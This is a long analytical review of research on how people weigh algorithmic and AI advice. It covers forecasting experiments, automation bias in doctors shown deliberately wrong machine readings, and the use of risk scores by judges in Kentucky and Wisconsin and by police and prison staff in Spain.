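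People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people. Averaging one's own guess with that of a similar stranger gives the best result, so the ideal weight on the stranger's guess is 0.5. An average of 314 independent guesses is so much more accurate than one guess that its ideal weight is almost 1. Participants gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they favored the algorithm but fell further short of its ideal weight.

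Expertise made people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 people recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. The comparison used only three forecasts, so it does not show that experts generally do worse with algorithmic advice.

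People react the opposite way when they see an algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Before the paid round, participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, the results of their own forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

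The model was the better choice for every group. It would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it and had less confidence in it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among those who had seen only its results and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's results and their own, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

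The effect recurred when people ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers, a task in which they made almost twice as much error as the model. The larger version of the study had 1,036 participants. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

Losing some confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes is reasonable updating, especially for someone who expected it to be nearly perfect. But it doesn't explain why people who had seen both the model's and the human's records preferred the human, who was the worse forecaster. In the first study, these people had about equal confidence in the model and in themselves, although the model's errors were smaller. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than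 in the human.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible, because the experiments measured people at different points. Logg and colleagues note that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

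Collins thinks people's usual mistake is to give machine advice too little weight, which he calls insufficient anchoring. He reanalysed a later experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people could modify a model's forecasts. Those who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the unadjusted model, while those who could change a limited number of forecasts made them worse. He also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and two colleagues, covering 370 effects from 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

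The law students in Worledge and colleagues' study may be an exception, because they could check the assistant's answers against the file. Someone forecasting a student's grade usually can't find out which of the model's predictions are wrong, so they will tend to do best by giving most of the weight to a model that is more accurate than they are.

Collins's generalisation also depends on the machine being better. Judges may find this harder to check than participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, who learned the true result after every practice forecast. A judge who detains a defendant with a high score never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble, so she may have too little feedback to develop justified trust or distrust.

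### What an experiment on anchoring must vary

To prove that people anchor on machine advice, researchers need to vary the number and its reliability separately. They could give many judges the same file with a score of either 30 or 70 and tell them, truthfully, how accurate the software has been. Giving the judges a number drawn at random would show whether they anchor at all, but not how much of their response to the real score is anchoring.

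Using software with several levels of accuracy would help distinguish anchoring from reasonable updating. Suppose that a judge's own errors have a variance of 100 and are independent of the machine's, and that she moves 40% of the way towards any number she sees.

| Source of the number | Best weight | Effect of always giving a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with error variance 25 | 0.8 | Moves much too little |
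| Machine with error variance 100 | 0.5 | Moves slightly too little |
| Machine with error variance 400 | 0.2 | Moves too far |
| Number from a hat | 0 | Moves too far |

The same habit would lead Collins to complain of insufficient anchoring in an experiment that used only the best machine, and would look like textbook anchoring in one that used only the hat. A person who updates well would instead give each source close to its best weight, which is zero for the hat.

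The researchers would also have to describe the software honestly and ask participants how accurate they believed it was. Otherwise, a judge who mistakes a poor machine for an excellent one will look like one who anchors. The researchers would need numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. They would also need a group that judged the same files for the same length of time without seeing the software's number, because calculating the best weight requires knowing how accurate people are unaided.

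An even more convincing test would change something that should affect anchoring but not reasonable updating. For instance, half of the judges could see a risk score of 70% and give their own estimate as a percentage, while the other half could see the same score but mark their estimate on an unnumbered line. If the first half moved further towards the score, the extra movement would be hard to defend as a response to evidence. Adomavicius and colleagues' experiment with matching displays came close to this test, but it used jokes, which have no correct rating.

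## Doctors shown a wrong machine reading

Researchers can often establish the right answer for a mammogram. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and three years of follow-up can confirm that there was none. Courts have no equivalent check on a defendant they detain. Medical researchers can therefore deliberately show doctors a wrong machine reading and count how often the doctors accept it. Doctors also resemble judges more than most volunteers do, because they have professional training and do similar tasks every day at work.

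### Prescribing with faulty alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one dangerous prescription, such as a drug that interacts badly with another. The software gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the danger for another three, and for the other three missed the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine.

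| Software | Students missed the dangerous prescription | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Danger missed, false alarm raised | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Most of the students followed the false alarm, although they could easily have caught the software's mistakes. Each alert linked to a standard drug reference. The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

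The software's failure to warn may not explain the whole increase in missed dangers, because every list in which it missed a danger also contained a false alarm. A student who had just removed a safe medicine may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking.

When the two columns are added together, correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 patients and faulty ones added about 86. The software would therefore have reduced errors overall if it had failed for fewer than one patient in three. This estimate treats both kinds of error as equally bad and assumes that students would behave the same way if failures were rarer. The second assumption is doubtful, because Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely more on highly accurate automation.

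An older meta-analysis, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that wrong advice from medical software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment with students, missed dangers rose by 58% in relative terms, and wrongly omitted medicines rose almost ninefold. But the students missed half the dangers even without software, so they had little knowledge with which to resist wrong advice, and specialists should do better.

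### Radiologists and a purported AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on follow-up care. They believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

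| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group did about twice as well as the others but still got more than half of the images wrong. This group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The moderately experienced readers were only slightly more accurate than the inexperienced ones, though they were significantly less likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

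Anyone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse than that because they also rejected good advice. In nearly one case in five, radiologists in all three groups saw the right category and still gave a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows a good deal of under-reliance as well as the over-reliance it is famous for.

The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm. Everyone saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment didn't measure unaided accuracy. If right suggestions helped these readers and wrong ones hurt them, their unaided accuracy was somewhere between 20% and 80%, and wrong suggestions caused only part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12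 in 40 is far higher than in systems used clinically.

### False alarms and missed cancers

Other researchers have had radiologists read the same images with and without AI, which supplies the missing baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the unchanged figure for very experienced readers doesn't rule out a modest effect.

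Filippo Pesapane and colleagues also varied when radiologists saw the AI's answer. In their experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. Radiologists who saw a wrong recommendation before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own reading first, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases.

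Some radiologists in the first condition would have chosen the wrong category without the AI, so 36.1% exaggerates its influence. The rate in the second condition counts only radiologists who had the right answer and gave it up, so it is better evidence of harm. As in Agudo and colleagues' experiment with witness statements, judging first did not stop people from changing their minds. The most experienced pair of radiologists gave up a correct answer in 28.3% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced pair. Both rates roughly halved when heatmaps showed which parts of the image the AI had relied on, but the heatmaps came in the last round, when everyone had already seen the images twice.

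Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The readers' median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%.

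The AI's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On healthy women's images that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly found no cancer 21% of the time alone and 39% of the time with the AI. One explanation is that the tool displayed a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked anything from 10 upwards, so a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 as reassurance, even though researchers count the mark as an error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged this image when reading alone, but only two did with the AI.

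Another explanation is that readers flagged fewer images in the second round. This would lower their detection of cancers and raise their accuracy on healthy women, and both changes occurred. Everyone read without the AI first, so the order of the rounds might have contributed. If it did, readers should also have found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly.

These experiments don't show that AI makes breast screening worse. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include many that doctors had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). If doctors missed some cancers because the AI didn't flag them, its help in finding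 others seems to have at least made up for those misses.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Because the decisions affected patients' care, the objection that nothing was at stake doesn't apply. The study suggests that doctors catch most errors of this kind, but far from all.

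### When expertise protects

Experience seems to help most when the AI points at something an expert can inspect and dismiss. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study could look at the marked vessel and recognise a harmless variation. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, readers have no mark to inspect, and Taib and colleagues' readers missed many more cancers with the AI despite their long careers. This pattern is only suggestive, because Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced radiologists accepted many wrong categories on images they could examine.

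Expertise may also need to match the task to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on this bias, of which nine detected it and four did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine tested online workers, or experts on unfamiliar tasks, and the three that tested experts on their real tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Online workers have less reason to check an answer carefully, so the survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation.

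This protection is only partial, but it is more than the German sentencing experiments found among experienced judges. Feedback could explain the difference, since a radiologist can learn from a biopsy that her reading was wrong.

Using AI may also weaken the skill that lets an expert resist its errors. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found an adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so the patients or the season might account for some of the fall. But if the endoscopists' skill did decline, tests on doctors who are new to AI will overestimate how well experts resist its errors after years of use.

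### Physicians who consulted a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 to see whether errors in a chatbot's advice mislead physicians who know about its weaknesses. The results appeared first as a preprint and then in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the design. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

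Assessors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and half of the cases contained no error, so the errors could have influenced at most about a third of the exposed group's answers. The effect on physicians who read a wrong suggestion was therefore probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

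The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the group shown errors may have scored lower either because wrong suggestions misled them or because they lacked correct ones. It also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it shows that physicians who took the course could still be misled, but not whether the course helped. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered protocol, lists 50 participants rather than 44, and the results of such a small trial could be sensitive to who dropped out.

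An earlier trial seemed to show the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and limited others to conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It seems the physicians would have done much better if they had followed the model more.

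But we can't conclude that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. Goh and colleagues suggested that they might have dismissed correct suggestions or stuck to their first impressions, but also that they might have written poor prompts and so never received good advice. Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and others in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions on patient care, though they took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

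Some doctors rely mainly on their own judgment. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but followed little of either. In the paper's own experiment, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The dermatologists' confidence in their own judgment may explain the difference, since they were classifying images in their specialty, while the other group was judging short descriptions of primary care patients.

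### Anchoring, saved effort or justified trust

Numerical anchoring could explain some of the mammography results, because BI-RADS categories are numbers and a reader might adjust too little from the machine's number. It can't explain why students missed dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared, and it poorly explains the influence of ChatGPT's written advice. Pesapane and colleagues describe radiologists abandoning a correct first reading as anchoring-related, but a radiologist anchored on her own first reading would have kept it. Their result shows that wrong advice changed radiologists' minds, but it doesn't show how.

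Doctors' own explanations suggest that they change their minds for a mixture of reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgment, or that they had some other or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust in the AI. People may not know why they changed their minds, but a resident who looks again at an overlooked spot is using the AI well, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

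There is good evidence from outside medicine that effort affects how often people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, perhaps because they were checking less or just getting used to the task.

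Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking suggests that experts keep looking at the image when they use an AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, a fall of about 6%, while their detection rate fell by almost half. Unless the few lost glances were the ones that would have landed on the tumours, readers mostly looked and then decided that nothing was wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people also made errors after viewing all the information they needed, an effect they call "looking but not seeing".

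Justified trust is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the doctors in these studies had reasons to believe the machine. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Experience at an ordinary screening clinic could also lead doctors to trust an AI. If six in 1,000 women there had cancer and the AI detected five of them, only about one in 1,000 of the women it cleared would have the disease. A reader with that experience would feel safe trusting the AI when it cleared an image, but would be wrong most of the time in Taib and colleagues' test, where 14 of the 20 cleared images contained cancer.

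A wrong machine reading may influence doctors mostly because it is advice, rather than because it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that people had written all of the advice, so only the label differed. However, Kennedy and colleagues found that lawyers and police officers gave slightly more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a judge's.

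## Courts, police and prisons that adopted risk scores

The doctors and volunteers in these experiments knew that someone was studying them, and a wrong answer usually harmed nobody. Bail judges, police officers and prison staff use risk scores in decisions that can keep someone in jail or leave someone in danger. If the moutonnier effect is strong in these jobs, their decisions should move towards the software's recommendations and stay there. In American courts, decisions have moved only a little, and in Kentucky and Virginia the change faded. Spanish police and prison staff, by contrast, almost always keep the score the software gives them.

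### Kentucky's reform of 2011

Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a judge takes a few minutes to decide the terms of the defendant's release. The judge can set money bail, which the defendant must post before leaving jail, or choose terms that involve no money. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2009, court staff calculated the score by hand using a 12-item checklist. For example, a defendant got 7 points for already having a case pending and 2 for having no verified local address. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk.

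Judges could ignore the risk level until June 2011, when House Bill 463 required them to consider it. The law also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail but had to give a reason. The legislature was worried about the cost of a growing jail and prison population and wanted fewer people held before trial.

The law professor Megan Stevenson published a study of the results in 2018. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger rise among those the tool rated low or moderate risk (The Intercept, 2020). More than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

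Even the early change was small compared with what the law recommended. In a report for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4. Judges as a group therefore moved about 11% of the way from their old practice to the recommended one. This resembles a weight of advice of 0.11, but it describes the group, and some judges may have complied fully while others ignored the law. The release rate probably rose less than the use of no-money terms because many defendants who now left without posting bail would have posted it before.

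Simoncini's account of gradual "capture" predicts the opposite of this drift back. If following the software is always the easier course, judges should have followed it more by 2016 than in 2011. However, Kentucky switched to a different scoring system in July 2013, so some of the decline could be a response to the new tool rather than a return to old habits.

Stevenson and Doleac have a political explanation. According to the summary *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), judges in Kentucky and Virginia have an incentive to appear "tough on crime" because of how they are selected. Kentucky's judges also faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. This explanation implies that judges might have followed a tool more readily if it had recommended detaining more people.

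### Uneven overrides

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright analysed 383,080 bail decisions that 563 Kentucky judges made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. Albright found that, after the reform, judges were more likely to override the no-money default for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

Much of this came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with a larger white population changed their practice more, so white defendants benefited more from the reform even if each judge treated her own defendants alike. These differences explained most of the widening gap among low-risk defendants. Among moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and accounted for the charges and criminal records that judges saw. Albright treats this as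 suggestive evidence that a judge can make different predictions for Black and white defendants with the same score.

A low rate of agreement with a machine is not a sign of careful independent judgment, since a judge may depart from a recommendation because of a fact in the file or because of the defendant's race. Albright quotes one Kentucky judge who found it hard to defer because he or she didn't really understand the mathematical model.

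### A recommendation added to an old score

Kentucky's reform also makes it possible to separate predictions from recommendations, which usually come together. A prediction is an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and a recommendation is advice on what the judge should do about it. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), Kentucky's judges could already see the predictions before June 2011, and the reform added recommendations without changing how the state calculated the predictions.

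Albright compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which now came with a recommendation against money bail, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions became about 50% more common in the cases with a recommendation. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding of 13 percentage points, since a rise from 26% to 39% would be an increase of 13 points and of 50%. The increase was about 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who got the recommendation despite having nearly the same scores as defendants just above it.

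These estimates are too high if some judges looked at the risk levels only once the law required it, because the reform would then have given them a prediction and a recommendation at once. To correct for this, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Any jump in judges' decisions there shows that they are using the label. By comparing the jump before and after the reform, Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

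Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see without software that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Anchoring on the score can't explain this result, because the score was the same before and after. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge follows a recommendation to release a man and he commits a crime, she shares the blame with whoever designed the recommendation instead of bearing it alone. This is the best evidence from real courts that fear of blame contributes to deference.

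This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same law made no-money release the default and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. A judge might have followed the recommendation to avoid writing a reason, or because she thought she should do what the legislature wanted. Neither motive involves trusting a machine, and the legislature might have achieved some of the same effect with a rule that involved no algorithm. The data also end in June 2013, so the 30% to 40% figure describes the first two years, not what remained in 2016.

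Albright describes two similar findings from elsewhere. Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, although the agency changed the underlying predictions at the same time. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on the offence and the defendant's record. When people miscalculated the recommendation, making it too high or too low, the sentence tended to be correspondingly longer or shorter than in similar cases.

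The guideline mistakes are the closest court equivalent of the wrong readings that researchers showed doctors. A judge had the file and could in principle have noticed that the recommendation didn't match it. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, lists the study as evidence of anchoring. But judges had good reason to think the calculation was right, so some may have trusted it rather than been anchored by it.

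### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that many American counties use. This avoided the doubt that comparisons over time always leave about what else changed. Kosuke Imai and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. Separate rules turn these scores and some other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, modify or ignore.

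The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. Assignment lasted 30 months, from 2017 to 2019.

Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Man and machine* also reports a later analysis of 1,891 cases, in which judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time but misjudged who would reoffend about as often as judges who did not see it. This was true for men and women and across racial groups.

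The trial had enough cases to rule out a large effect but not a modest one. If each group had about 945 cases and the outcome occurred in about 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about four percentage points. Kentucky's release rate rose by four points, and the Wisconsin trial could have missed an effect of that size.

An average can also hide deference. Suppose that high scores led judges to demand cash from 20 defendants they would otherwise have released, and low scores led them to release 20 from whom they would have demanded cash. The overall rate of cash bail would be unchanged, although the PSA had changed 40 decisions. The rate of mistakes could stay the same too, if the scores prevented about as many mistakes as they caused. The most direct measure of the moutonnier effect is how much more often judges reach the recommended decision when they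 see the recommendation than when they don't. The 70% figure gives only one of the two rates needed for this comparison.

Another difficulty is that judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. A judge who learns from the PSA that an old conviction matters less than she thought may apply the lesson to cases without a score, which would make her decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with various biases in how they respond to scores, to see how much these biases would change the estimated effect. A trial's result may depend on which judges took part and how cases were assigned, as well as on the tool.

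The Dane County judges may have been right to override the PSA as often as they did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the PSA's recommendations with decisions judges made without it. According to the summary in *Man and machine*, the PSA was wrong more often than the judges and recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended, so on these figures more deference would have made decisions worse.

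Researchers need to know what else a judge saw to tell why she departed from the score. They have this information for a related trial in four Utah counties. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there decided cases on an online system, using the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up, and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same materials, so they can compare defendants who looked alike to the judge. They could not do this if the judge had also watched the defendant in court or heard from a lawyer.

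### Whether overrides improve decisions

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang asked whether judges who override a bail algorithm have useful information that the algorithm lacks. This is hard to test, mainly because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release many of the people whom strict judges would detain, and the researchers used those cases to learn how such people behave after release.

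The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have done so, the judge's overrides led to four more failures without releasing more people. Matching the release rates matters because a judge who is simply stricter than the algorithm has made a choice about values, not a mistake in prediction.

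About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. According to *Man and machine*, these better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an address outside the state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was tiny and these differences are suggestive at best.

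Most of these judges relied on the tool too little, like the participants in the algorithm aversion experiments, who preferred their own forecasts to a better model's. This doesn't contradict the Dane County result, because the tools and the judges were different. We therefore can't call frequent overrides a success or a failure of human judgment without knowing how good the particular tool is.

Judges in Virginia also often overrode their software. The state introduced a tool in 2003 to identify people who could safely avoid prison, and Stevenson and Doleac studied its use in sentencing. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges were more lenient than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than its advice implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending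 would have risen slightly. As in Kentucky, the tool's influence shrank over time.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions bears directly on Garapon's worry about software that predicts judges. The researchers trained one model to predict defendants' behaviour and another to predict judges' decisions. Decisions based on the model of the judges reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. A judge's decisions contain a sensible pattern along with inconsistencies, such as giving too much weight to the current charge on one day and not on another. A model keeps much of the pattern and removes much of the inconsistency, so judges who followed it might make better decisions on average, even though it was trained only on judges' decisions. However, it would also preserve any mistake that most judges share.

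### The overall evidence from American courts

*Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It finds no sign that judges use the tools as a shortcut, and argues that the evidence from Virginia should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias.

The first conclusion is well supported, although the largest body of evidence is weak. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk tools. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would cut the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, often because places that adopted a tool were also trying to jail fewer people in other ways.

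The conclusion about automation bias goes further than the evidence. Low overall compliance doesn't rule out over-reliance when the software is wrong, and none of these studies planted errors or counted how many errors judges caught. The sentencing guideline study suggests that judges would have missed some. The review also doesn't discuss Albright's finding that recommendations changed decisions even when they contained no new information. The evidence comes mostly from a few American tools that resemble checklists. Garapon was concerned about tools that forecast other judges' decisions, and none of these do.

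### Spanish staff who keep the score

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for estimating the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much protection the police give her. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases. The rules allow officers to raise the level but not to lower it.

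Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. In 2021 the journalists Saura and Aragó reported a similar figure for RisCanvi in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, writing that prison staff had disagreed with the software in only 3.2% of cases.

Some people cite these figures as proof that the human overseer is a rubber stamp. They may be right, but agreement alone proves little. Suppose that an officer and a machine each rate 90% of cases as low risk, and that neither knows anything about the other's answers. If their ratings are completely unrelated, they will still agree in 82% of cases:

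agreement = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

If a person and a risk tool each rate 90% of cases "low" and 10% "high", independently of each other, both ratings will be "low" in about 81% of cases and "high" in about 1%. They would therefore agree about 82% of the time by chance, even if neither were any good at the task. If 95% of their ratings matched, only the other 13 percentage points would need an explanation. The person might have deferred to the tool, or both ratings might reflect the same bruises, threats and earlier reports.

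*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The researchers built small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as a defendant's age and earlier warrants, to reproduce each magistrate's choices. After they set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, the trees matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. The magistrates can't have been deferring to these trees, because the researchers built them afterwards. The match is also less impressive than it looks, because the magistrates refused a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, in 82.5% of all the cases, and a rule that always predicted refusal would have matched that share.

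VioGén's rules inflate its agreement rate further. An officer who forms her own view of every case might think the software's risk level is too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 5%. The rules let her raise the level but not lower it, so the records would show that she kept it in 95% of cases, the same figure Eticas reported. Yet she would have disagreed with it in 10% of cases and never deferred when she had a choice. Real officers may not behave this way, but the 95% figure isn't enough to tell whether they do.

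The officer also supplies the answers that VioGén uses to calculate the risk level. If she thinks a woman is in serious danger, she may interpret an ambiguous threat as a grave one when she fills in the questionnaire, and the software will produce a higher level. Her judgment has then affected the score before she confirms it. An officer who knows the questionnaire well could also choose answers to get the level she wants. How often this happens is unknown, but every case would count as agreement with the machine.

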